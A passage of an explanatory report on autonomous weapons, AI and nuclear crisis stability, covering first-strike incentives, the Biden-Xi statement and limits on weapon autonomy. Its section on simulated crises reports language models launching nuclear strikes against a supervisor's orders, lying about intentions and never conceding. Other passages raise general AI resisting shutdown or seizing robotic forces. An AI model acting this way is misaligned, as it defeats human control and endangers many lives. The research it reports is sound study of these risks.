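According to Grauer, Horowitz's 2019 article also argues that leaders may hesitate because they don't know how reliably their own weapons will work or how the enemy has programmed its weapons to respond. Suppose a surprise attack by a swarm is worth −40 if it works, but −100 if it fails and the enemy retaliates with full force. If leaders think it has a 70 per cent chance of working, F is −58 and the threshold rises from 40 to 58 per cent.

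Automatic defences also seem helpful at first. A gun like the Phalanx doesn't need a rested crew or a day's warning, so an enemy gains less from surprise. If such defences halve the damage from being struck first, S goes from −100 to −50, and with F at −40 the threshold doubles from 40 to 80 per cent.

But the same defences would protect a country from retaliation after it had struck first. If they halve that damage as well, F becomes −20 and the threshold returns to 40 per cent. They may even work better against retaliation, because the enemy would have fewer missiles left to fire. With F at −10, the threshold would be 20 per cent, lower than if neither side had defences. This is a familiar objection to missile defence, and making the defence faster doesn't remove it. It applies most strongly to systems that protect a whole country. A gun that can defend only its own ship is much less likely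 to encourage anyone to start a war.

The attacker's advantage may also depend on how many weapons each side has. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe built a formal model, which Grauer also reviews, of what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more in a technology. They studied cyber weapons and found that investment helped attackers first and defenders later. They suggest that drone swarms could follow the same pattern. A few drones can get through gaps in a thin defence, but if both sides have thousands, the defender may be able to cover every gap. This is encouraging for the long run, but a crisis could come while attackers still have the advantage.

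Caitlin Talmadge's study of Cold War evidence, in the same collection, suggests that new weapons seldom created pressure to escalate by themselves. They more often sped up escalation that had political or military causes.

Ellsberg's distinction between vulnerable and protected weapons is probably more useful than a single judgment about all autonomous weapons. A thousand drones packed into containers near a border resemble the American missiles in Europe, because they are dangerous in a first strike but easy to destroy before they launch. The same drones would give an enemy little reason to attack early if they were scattered over a large area and held back for defence.

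### Finding missiles and submarines

The stakes are much higher if conventional weapons threaten nuclear ones. A second-strike force is the nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. It is the main reason starting a nuclear war looks almost as bad as suffering a first strike, which corresponds to F at −95 in the example. States usually protect these weapons by hiding them on submarines or on trucks that move around the country.

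Horowitz (2026) explains how narrow AI might help find missile trucks and submarines. Drones could watch the trucks while software combined their pictures with other intelligence quickly enough to follow each one. At sea, sensors could listen where submarines have to pass, such as between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research programme, sought to train software to track better than people do. Such software could make a first strike more tempting if an enemy could use it to locate targets, even though the software itself would not fire anything.

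The practical obstacles are large. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres in half an hour. If a missile takes that long to arrive and the attacker loses sight of the truck at launch, the truck could be anywhere within an area of about 1,250 square kilometres, or somewhat less if it has to stay on roads. The attacker therefore has to keep watching every truck and send each new position to a weapon in flight, while the other side tries to hide the trucks.

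The attacker also has to succeed almost every time. If it has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 trucks, and the chances are independent, it destroys all of them only about 8 per cent of the time. On average, two or three survive, each carrying at least one nuclear missile. Submarines are probably even safer, because underwater drones have limited power and can't easily send back what they hear. Horowitz argues that tracking submarines would require better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI.

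*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, an interview with two security researchers, discusses two other ways AI might prevent a second strike, by disabling the enemy's command networks or by improving missile defence. The researchers think AI probably won't prevent one.

Cheap drones have already destroyed some nuclear-capable aircraft. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with more than 100 small drones that it had smuggled into Russia on trucks. American officials estimated that the drones destroyed about ten warplanes, including strategic bombers. Russia didn't respond with nuclear weapons. The attack did little to weaken its second-strike force, because its submarines and land-based missiles were unharmed. The same attack on a country that kept all its nuclear weapons at a few air bases would have been far more dangerous.

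Altmann and Sauer add that the possibility of a first strike can cause trouble even if the strike is unlikely to succeed. Leaders who believe that swarms could reach their missiles or command posts may become more nervous and suspicious, and may then put their forces on higher alert, which makes a mistake more likely.

### The fear of losing command

A country's weapons may survive an attack that kills the people who can order their use. Leaders who fear this have two obvious remedies. They can launch on warning, firing after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. Or they can delegate launch authority in advance, so local commanders can fire if they lose contact with the capital. Launching on warning leaves little time to discover a false alarm, and delegating authority lets more people decide to launch.

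Horowitz argues that fast conventional warfare could push states towards both. Leaders might fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. Imminent defeat also lowers P, because waiting no longer means peace. If waiting is worth −30 even without a nuclear attack, while F is −40 and S is −100, the threshold falls from 40 per cent to about 14. Horowitz also notes, as a counterargument, that nuclear-armed states have long planned for losing a conventional war, but those plans may assume that defeat takes days or weeks.

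Bases and networks that serve both nuclear and conventional forces increase the danger. Acton (2018) notes that Russia keeps nuclear-capable bombers at the same bases as other aircraft, and that some Chinese missile bases control both nuclear and non-nuclear units. China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan conventional attacks on such targets. An autonomous weapon that hunts for air-defence radars or command posts could not distinguish those that also serve a nuclear force unless its target profile included that information.

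### Petrov and Perimeter

Automation brought nuclear risks long before machine learning. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, indicated that American missiles were on their way. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the false alarm. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than the five missiles the system showed.

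Horowitz says that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. This may be slightly overstated, because his superiors could still have waited for confirmation from ground radars, though they would have had only minutes. Petrov had the advantage of knowing something about how wars start, which the satellites couldn't measure. A modern program might be better at telling sunlight from a rocket flame, but developers would have to train it on simulated attacks, and a duty officer with automation bias might be less willing than Petrov to overrule it.

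Perimeter, a Soviet system often called "Dead Hand", automated part of the response to a nuclear attack. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In the usual account, which Horowitz gives, the system tried to contact the General Staff in Moscow if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody answered, it transferred launch authority to local commanders and fired rockets that broadcast the order to attack the United States. These steps require sensors, radios and a few fixed rules, but no machine learning. The American system for sending launch orders also worked automatically, but only after a person activated it.

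A system like Perimeter could improve crisis stability. If retaliation would follow even after an attack had killed the leadership, the enemy would gain less from striking first. The leaders would also be under less pressure to respond to an alarm that might be false. But the system can deter only an enemy that knows it exists, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. The system also has to work reliably, since a false detection during a communications failure could cause it to send local commanders an order that nobody in Moscow intended.

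Some Americans have proposed something similar. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States may need an automated, AI-based response system because an attack could cripple its command network before anybody could retaliate. It also cites critics who reply that such systems can fail. The paper describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. VRYAN was essentially an attempt to calculate q. Its results could be no better than the reports fed into it, some of which came from intelligence officers whom Moscow had told to look for signs of an attack.

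### Three stages of trust

Horowitz's 2026 article tries to explain why both pessimists and optimists about AI and nuclear weapons could be right. Pessimists worry about faulty warnings, better tracking of hidden weapons, nuclear-armed drones, and the speed of conventional war. Optimists reply that armed forces want their weapons to work, test them carefully, and dislike giving up control. They add that software that recognises a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. The Texas National Security Review podcast *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) describes the idea that AI could improve stability as by far the minority view.

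Horowitz thinks the answer depends partly on how far people trust a technology compared with how well it works, and he divides its life into three stages:

1. In the automation bias period, people trust a new technology more than they should. An early-warning centre might cut its staff, or leaders might take risks in a crisis because they believe their surveillance is better than it is.
2. In the trust gap period, accidents and disappointments have made people too sceptical, even though the technology has improved. Horowitz compares this to Union generals in the American Civil War, who were slow to adopt breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked well. An officer might similarly ignore good software that has correctly identified a false alarm.
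3. In the calibrated period, experience has brought trust into line with performance, and both kinds of mistake become less common.

He considers the automation bias period the most dangerous, and the swarm attack that might fail shows why. Leaders who correctly gave the attack a 70 per cent chance of working had a threshold of 58 per cent. If they believed the maker's promise of 95 per cent, F would be −43 and the threshold would fall to 43 per cent, although the swarm was the same.

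The model usefully corrects the idea that better technology is automatically safer or more dangerous. But it isn't really a forecast, because it doesn't give the length of each stage or a reliable way to tell which stage an armed force has reached. Horowitz accepts that some technologies skip the cycle and that an early accident can set adoption back. He also thinks a little excess distrust could be useful in a missile-warning centre. Frequent updates are another problem, because officers who have learned how far to trust one version of a program may have to start again with the next.

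Besides trust, he expects the outcome to depend on how quickly AI improves and whether people can operate complex systems without serious accidents. The type of government also matters, because a dictator who distrusts his officers may prefer software that can't disobey, even if it is less reliable.

Horowitz's central claim is that the more confident a state is that its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike, the less likely it is to automate them in dangerous ways, because it has less to gain from extra speed. A state that fears losing its weapons in the first hour may accept a higher risk of accidents in return for a better chance of retaliating.

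### States with small arsenals

If Horowitz is right, the danger should be greatest where arsenals are small. Texas National Security Review's *Strategic Stability in a Rapidly Changing World* (2026) quotes the political scientist Harold Trinkunas as saying that Cold War stability rested on an unusual relationship between two countries, each with many nuclear weapons and a secure second-strike capability. Few of today's nuclear rivals fit that description.

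A first strike is more promising against a small force. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each mobile launcher has only an 8 per cent chance of destroying all 50, but a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten. For this reason, as Schelling noted, limiting missiles can make war more likely, contrary to the usual view, when surprise attack is the concern. A modest improvement in tracking could therefore frighten a country with ten launchers while hardly affecting one with hundreds.

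Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that automation might tempt. North Korea fits quite well. Under a law it passed in September 2022, if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately". This may only mean that officers have orders to fire without further instructions, as nobody outside the country has shown that a machine would make the decision. Even so, it is what one would expect from leaders who fear losing command. The evidence is weaker for Pakistan, which has reason to worry about India's larger conventional forces but hasn't announced anything comparable.

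Other countries fit Horowitz's claim less well. Britain has a small arsenal, but it always keeps a submarine with nuclear missiles at sea. Each submarine has a safe holding a handwritten letter from the prime minister, with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. The letter addresses the same problem as Perimeter. Britain supports the claim only because the claim is about confidence, not the number of warheads.

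China's behaviour is harder to explain. For decades it had a small, fairly vulnerable arsenal, yet it reportedly kept most warheads separate from their missiles in peacetime. Its arsenal has grown quickly in recent years, and the Pentagon says it is moving towards launch on warning. If a larger arsenal made China's leaders more confident, they should have become more patient. But they may have become less confident, because American sensors and missile defences improved at the same time.

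Russia is an even bigger problem for the theory. Russia and the United States have the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, yet Russia is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, and its officials have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. The Soviet Union built at least part of Perimeter when it had tens of thousands of warheads. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than America's. This is plausible, but if a state with a huge arsenal can still have low confidence, the theory needs a way to measure confidence before a state decides what to automate. Otherwise, one could call any state that takes a risk insecure after the fact.

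The claim still seems a good guide to incentives, even if it doesn't predict every country's choices. It also suggests that a country can make itself less safe by tracking its rival's nuclear weapons too well. The rival might respond by delegating launch authority or automating its retaliation, which would create a new way for a war to start by accident.

### The statement by Biden and Xi

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz treats this agreement as evidence that rivals can cooperate to avoid an accidental war. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. Russia has not joined either statement.

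The agreement required little of either government, since neither had announced a plan to let software launch nuclear weapons. It isn't a treaty and has no means of verification. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons. A president could keep that decision and still rely on automated warnings, and might have only a few minutes to find out whether they were wrong. The agreement also doesn't restrict conventional weapons that might threaten the other side's missiles or command posts.

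A wider version might help, but the states whose participation matters most have the least reason to join. Horowitz notes that a government afraid of losing its leadership in a fast attack may accept the risk of an accident to have an automatic trigger. The same difficulty could affect his proposed agreement on incidents with autonomous weapons. North Korea would give up far more than Britain by promising that a person will always decide, because Britain can expect someone on a submarine to survive and make the decision.

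## Whether the danger requires general intelligence

Unwanted attacks and escalation don't seem to require general intelligence. It is much less clear that weapons with narrow AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale some researchers fear from general AI, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that fairly limited systems can be hard to control if there are enough of them or if they are connected to important decisions. But they argue that every step from a local failure to a permanent disaster needs its own evidence, because people live in many different places and can often adapt.

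### What general intelligence would add to each premise

The first premise is that machines outperform people at parts of an engagement. The tiny network that steers the MonoRace drone beat world champions, and a more general system would probably fly no better. General intelligence might help more with identifying targets. A person who sees an aircraft climbing along an airline route can use what they know about airliners to interpret it, while a narrow classifier has only its sensor data and its training. A general system might well be safer at this task.

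The second premise, that armies let machines choose targets, also holds without general intelligence. Armies in Ukraine already let rather mediocre software do this because jamming leaves them few alternatives. They could delegate more to a general system, perhaps including the planning of a whole campaign, so one mistake could affect much more than one search area.

General intelligence would make the biggest difference to the third premise, that people can't correct errors in time. A narrow weapon may be too fast to stop or out of reach, but it won't resist being stopped, whereas a general system with aims of its own might. But a general system might also learn of a ceasefire and turn back without an order.

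The fourth premise does not require general intelligence, because an automatic reaction needs only a sensor and a rule for firing back. A system that understood diplomacy could recognise a pause in the fighting as an offer to stop, but it could also exploit the pause.

The fifth premise is about leaders, who started wars out of fear long before computers existed. General AI might give them new reasons to be afraid, and it might also advise them.

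### The report about a Chinese ship

False intelligence produced with AI has already come close to causing a military confrontation. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in September that the report was false and that an analyst had used AI to produce it (*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

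*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst working for Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board by the time officials examined the underlying intelligence and found the error.

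The account relies on four anonymous sources, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command did not immediately comment. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source said the report "almost started a war", which may be an exaggeration. In 1993, with no chatbot involved, the United States wrongly accused the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious but had agreed to the inspection, and no fighting followed. An armed boarding during a regional war would have been riskier.

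People believed the chatbot's answer, and the report's familiar format probably made it more convincing. As at Minab, staff acted on information that nobody had properly checked. Speed had little to do with the mistake, because a ship moves slowly and officials still had time to look at the evidence, unlike the Patriot crew that had about a minute to identify a Tornado. Even if the officials had missed the error, the boarding party could have opened the containers before anyone decided what to do next.

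### Language models in simulated crises

Chatbots run on large language models, which are much closer to general intelligence than a Phalanx or a Harpy. Researchers have tested how these models behave in invented crises. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, models led eight countries for 14 simulated days and could choose from 27 actions. None of the models de-escalated during a simulation, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models in 2025. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reports that these models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning did not remove the danger.

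Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and could lie about them. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing.

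GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other two models. With one, it always used them and won six out of eight games. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one test may be dangerous in another. The deadline was only a limit on the number of turns, so it tested how a model responds to running out of turns, not how it responds when it has seconds to react.

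The game also included accidents, which make it slightly more like a malfunctioning weapon. It occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew the change was unintended. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents pushed GPT-5.2 there twice from choices that were already extreme. Similar accidents would have mattered much less if GPT-5.2 had been choosing diplomatic protests.

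These results are alarming, but the game probably encouraged aggression. Every game had a winner, and in some scenarios a player was told that its opportunity might not come again.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) got much less aggressive answers by asking single questions. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 76 crisis scenarios with five options each. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini chose to use the weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

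The length of Payne's games explains part of the gap between the two studies. They averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions across both players. If each decision had an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include it. That is far below 95 per cent, so the deadlines, the pressure to win and the other player's moves probably explain much of the rest.

The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the options, and got the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues also cite a finding from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

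An AI model that advises leaders could do harm by making a bad option look reasonable. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a model would most likely influence such a decision through the assessments and options it gave to leaders. They would usually have time to ask again or consult somebody else. If the model gave a different answer the second time, they would at least have a reason to distrust both answers.

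### How many people could drones kill?

Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that different catastrophes dominate at different levels of AI ability, so one shouldn't assume that only the most capable systems are dangerous. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) report in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* that the pair think very large drone swarms could in principle cause a global catastrophe, possibly because of a mistaken command, but are more likely to cause widespread instability.

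Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, gives a rough calculation. Killing ten billion people with one $30 drone each would cost $300 billion, even if every drone worked and nobody resisted. Small drones have a range of only one or two kilometres, so something else would have to carry them close to every person on Earth. Turchin therefore thinks swarms could threaten humanity only if several conditions held together:

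- Drones would have to cost less than $10 each, and perhaps less than $1.
- Their range, including any larger drones that carried them, would have to exceed 1,000 kilometres.
- Defences would have to lag behind, and the world would have to be in severe conflict.
- General AI would have to arrive late enough for anyone to build the swarms first.

Turchin guesses that the chance of extinction is about 1 per cent, but gives no calculation or time period. He considers it much more likely that drones would add to the destruction of a world war, alongside nuclear and biological weapons.

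Maas and colleagues use a lower threshold, counting an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people in several regions within a few years. They cite an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre that killing 100,000 people with drones would cost $40 million. Aguirre assumed that each drone costs $100 and that half of them fail, then doubled the total to cover delivery. His figure is within the estimated price range of one North Korean nuclear warhead, $18 million to $53 million. On the same assumptions, killing a million people would cost $400 million, which many governments could afford.

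Maas and colleagues still doubted that anyone could soon obtain enough drones, partly because of a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. That forecast has proved far too low. If Beskrestnov's figure is right, Ukraine shoots down fifteen times that many Molniyas in a month.

Their conclusion has held up better than the forecast. Russia and Ukraine have used millions of drones, yet all the weapons in that war have killed several hundred thousand people in almost five years. Many drones miss or lose their signal, and many attack vehicles or buildings. An estimate of one death for every two drones is therefore much too high for a war between armies that defend themselves, though unprotected civilians would be easier to kill.

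A more pessimistic essay, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, describes some autonomous weapons as scalable weapons of mass destruction. It also argues that autonomous weapons make war more likely, and that this outweighs the lives saved by keeping soldiers out of combat. The second argument seems stronger because it doesn't require the weapons to do most of the killing.

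### Limited ammunition and human supply

A narrow weapon that has gone wrong eventually runs out of the supplies it needs to keep attacking. If 100,000 single-use drones attacked people by mistake and half of them killed one person each, 50,000 people would die. That would be an enormous crime or accident, but the killing would then stop unless somebody launched more drones.

If every drone in a fleet of 100,000, including the new ones, could build one copy of itself a month and none were used up, there would be about 410 million after a year. No existing weapon can reproduce like this. Drones need batteries, explosives and spare parts, and the people who run the mines, factories and trucks that supply them can stop working.

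A narrow weapon also can't invent a new tactic when the old one stops working. If it recognises trucks by their shape, people can hide the trucks or build decoys. Its owners could change its software to counter this, but after an accident they would be trying to stop it.

Turchin points out that if a huge robot army already existed, a program only a few lines long could turn it against everyone by telling it to find a human, kill them and repeat. This is a good reason not to build such an army. But keeping the army supplied while its victims tried to cut it off would be harder than writing the program. It would take planning across many kinds of work, which would need general intelligence, whether human or artificial.

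Cyber weapons are a partial exception, because simple software can copy itself. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that was aimed mainly at Ukraine but spread to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya had no general intelligence and nobody could recall it, though it isn't known to have killed anyone.

Critch and Tsimerman's *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical automated war that kills almost everyone. Countries trade less with each other and put AI in charge of fleets of tens of millions of drones. Leaders who want to look tough write "red lines" into the software, and the drones attack whenever a rival crosses one. Each counterattack goes too far and crosses another line. Leaders could try to stop, but they fear looking weak to their own people.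 The fighting spreads around the world, and the machines keep fighting as people die.

The start of the story, a flash war combined with an ordinary political reluctance to back down, is fairly plausible. But the ending depends on machines with human-like dexterity and decision-making, which Critch and Tsimerman assume have taken over much of the countries' mining, manufacturing and farming. These machines remove the limits on ammunition and supply, and together they can do a large share of what people do. The scenario is useful for showing how rigid rules could start a war, but it isn't good evidence that today's narrow weapons could finish one in this way.

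### Nuclear war and mixed systems

Narrow weapons could exceed these limits by starting a nuclear war. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, enough for such a war to kill hundreds of millions of people. A drone that struck the wrong ship, or software that made a country fear for its second-strike force, would only have to contribute to the decision to use those warheads. Maas and colleagues consider the combination of AI and nuclear weapons significantly more dangerous than drone swarms.

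Even a small chance that a mistaken attack leads to nuclear war may matter. Suppose nuclear-armed rivals suffer one deadly mistaken attack every ten years, 2 per cent of these attacks lead to war, and 10 per cent of those wars become nuclear. The annual chance of nuclear war from such attacks would then be one in 5,000, or about 1 per cent over 50 years. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

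In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that soot from a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to cause more than five billion deaths from famine. The estimate depends heavily on how much soot the fires would produce, which researchers dispute. Even if the estimate is correct, billions of people would survive. Narrow weapons would not plan to hunt down the survivors or prevent them from rebuilding, whereas a general AI trying to keep power might.

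The distinction between narrow and general systems may also become harder to apply to weapons. According to Schuler, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 includes AI support from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", or carrying out the steps of an attack. A language model might propose the targets while narrow software in each drone finds and hits them. The language model could then make a convincing mistake that people have too little time to correct once the attack is under way. If the analyst's false report had put the Chinese ship on a target list for drones without a data link, officials would have had to find the error before launch.

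Narrow weapons could also make a general system more dangerous. Turchin suggests that an AI that cannot yet build its own weapons might take over existing robotic forces. It would still have to keep those forces supplied.

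## Limits that could keep autonomous weapons under control

People control some autonomous weapons mainly through limits they set beforehand, such as what the weapon may hit, where, and for how long, because they have little or no chance to intervene later. A ship's captain who has five seconds after detection can't make much use of a veto, and nobody can recall a drone that has no antenna. Engineers can build many of the limits into the weapon itself. Governments disagree about which limits to require, and even about the standard they should meet.

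### Meaningful human control and appropriate judgment

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It wanted a standard that a person could not meet by pressing a fire button whenever a computer prompted them, knowing nothing else about the target. States have never agreed on a definition. Most versions require people to limit a weapon's use, understand it well enough to predict what it will do, and be able to stop it.

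Some versions drop the last requirement. Horowitz and Scharre suggested in 2015 that people have meaningful control if they make a conscious, informed decision to use a weapon, know enough about the target and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful, and are properly trained to use a weapon that has been properly tested. On this version, a crew that fires a HARM at a radar it has located can have meaningful control of a missile it can't recall. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different test in 2018, under which a weapon's behaviour has to respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, and at least one of those people has to understand the weapon and be answerable for the result. A drone that keeps attacking after a ceasefire fails this test even if it works exactly as designed.

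In the United States, Directive 3000.09 instead requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Arms Control Today noted that the 2023 revision still did not explain "appropriate levels". The US government had defended the vagueness in a 2018 paper, arguing that the right level differs between weapons, situations, and even functions of one weapon. In March 2026, American delegates in Geneva opposed the term "human control" and reportedly offered "good faith human judgment and care" instead.

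A commander can exercise judgment once, at launch, while control suggests something ongoing. A Phalanx with an alert sailor at the display probably meets both standards. The drones in the reported test near Chasiv Yar would fail most versions of meaningful human control, since the crew could neither see what the drones attacked nor stop them. But an official could argue that sending them into an area full of enemy soldiers met the American standard of human judgment. The Americans reasonably worry that requiring every weapon to be stoppable would outlaw many ordinary missiles, but their own standard doesn't restrain much because almost any weapon can meet it.

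### Which limit helps with which failure

Control can fail because of a malfunction, a situation the designers didn't foresee, a new reason to call off the attack after launch, or enemy deception, and no single limit deals with all four.

Restricting the type of target mainly helps with unforeseen situations, because a weapon set to attack only tanks has fewer ways to mistake a harmless object for a target. The usual proposal, to allow only objects that are military by nature, protects civilians but does little to prevent escalation. A neighbouring country's destroyer meets that rule even if the country is not in the war, and hitting one by mistake is among the most likely ways to widen a conflict. To prevent that, the target profile would have to exclude crewed ships and aircraft from countries outside the war, which sensors can't always recognise.

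A limit on area is better suited to this problem because it keeps a weapon away from borders, shipping lanes and other countries' patrols even if its recognition software is badly wrong. However, the limit depends on the weapon's position readings, which jamming can make unreliable. The weapon should therefore abort when its position is uncertain or when it reaches the boundary.

Limiting how long a weapon can search reduces the chance that the situation changes after launch. Suppose civilian vehicles enter an area at random, on average once every two hours. The chance that at least one arrives is about 8 per cent during a ten-minute search and about 71 per cent during a search of two and a half hours.

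An expiry mechanism makes a weapon harmless after a set time, ideally through a part that works even if the main software has failed. The 1996 rules on landmines already require this for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least 90 per cent must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup, such as a battery that runs down, must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

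A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage from a shared fault. In the earlier example, 200 weapons carry out 800 engagements in 20 minutes, and half are wrong. If each weapon has to stop after one attack until a person approves another, there are 100 wrong engagements instead of 400. If the whole group has to stop after 20 attacks, there are about ten, but this cap requires the weapons to communicate or a crew to launch them in small batches. Batches also give people a chance to notice the fault, but only if somebody can see what the first attacks hit. If half of all engagements are wrong, the chance that the first ten are all correct is about one in 1,000.

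Pauses that require renewed approval can help with all four failures, provided the supervisor learns something new during the pause. The designers also have to decide what the weapon does if no answer arrives. If it stops, an enemy can disarm it by jamming the link, but if it continues, the pause provides no control whenever the link fails. An armed force can normally pause only its own weapons, whereas the exchange that paused trading in 2010 did so for everyone.

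Using different software on different drones limits how many a single fault can affect. If a fleet of 200 drones is split evenly among four recognition programs, a fault in one program affects 50 drones. But separate programs can still fail together. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version was highly reliable in a million simulated cases, but they failed together far more often than expected by chance, with up to eight wrong on the same case. Programs trained on the same pictures of tanks would probably share even more weaknesses.

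Testing can reveal malfunctions and some unforeseen situations, but it takes many tests to show that a failure is rare. A weapon that passes 300 independent tests without an error could still have an error rate of about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ordinary tests also reveal little about how an enemy might trick the weapon. A navy needs a team to try to fool it, and a new team after each repair, because repaired versions of the Go-playing program KataGo lost to newly trained attackers.

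### A defensive gun and a search drone

A ship's Phalanx and a single-use drone that searches for tanks without a data link could accept very different limits.

| Limit | Phalanx | Search drone |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Already limited to fast objects closing on the ship | Tanks and artillery only, at the cost of missing other targets |
| Area | Short range, with some directions blocked | A small box around a reported position |
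| Duration | Hours, while an attack is likely | Minutes |
| Number of attacks | Only the ammunition limit | One, because the drone destroys itself |
| Expiry | An automatic return to manual mode when the threat has passed | A fuze that disarms if the drone finds nothing |
| Renewed approval | Between raids, but not between missiles | Only if the drone can regain contact |
| Varied software | Expensive, with only one or two guns per ship | Fairly cheap across a large batch |
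| Testing by a hostile team | Yes | Yes |

A tight limit on area barely reduces the drone's usefulness, because it can't search much ground anyway. If it flies at 15 metres a second and its camera covers a strip 100 metres wide, it searches 0.9 square kilometres in ten minutes. Searching everything within five kilometres of a point would take it more than 14 hours. Letting it roam the whole circle would therefore gain its owners little and leave them unable to predict where it will strike. The limit is a bigger handicap if the target has moved since somebody last saw it.

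The Phalanx gun can't wait for human approval between missiles, but a person nearby can switch it off after the raid. Limiting the directions in which it can fire also helps. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American frigate *Jarrett* had its Phalanx in automatic mode when the battleship *Missouri* released chaff, strips of metal that confuse radar. The gun fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*. Nobody was hurt. Blocking fire toward the battleship would have prevented this, but it would also have left a gap for a missile coming from that direction.

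### What the Pentagon requires

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 already contains some of these limits. Weapons have to work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. They have to finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they have to stop or ask an operator for instructions. Engineers have to retest a weapon if its software changes, including through learning. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces use them.

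The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. It also doesn't ban any kind of weapon, according to Breaking Defense's account of what Horowitz, the Pentagon official then in charge of the revision, told reporters in 2023. It exempts cyber weapons as well as mines, although cyber operations are among the most likely places for a flash war. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for "urgent military need".

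It isn't clear how much the review has restrained anyone. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed a review, Breaking Defense reported. That could mean the rule had discouraged weapons that would need one, or that the exemptions covered everything the armed forces wanted. The Pentagon still discloses little about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress now requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of these weapons, and notice of any waiver.

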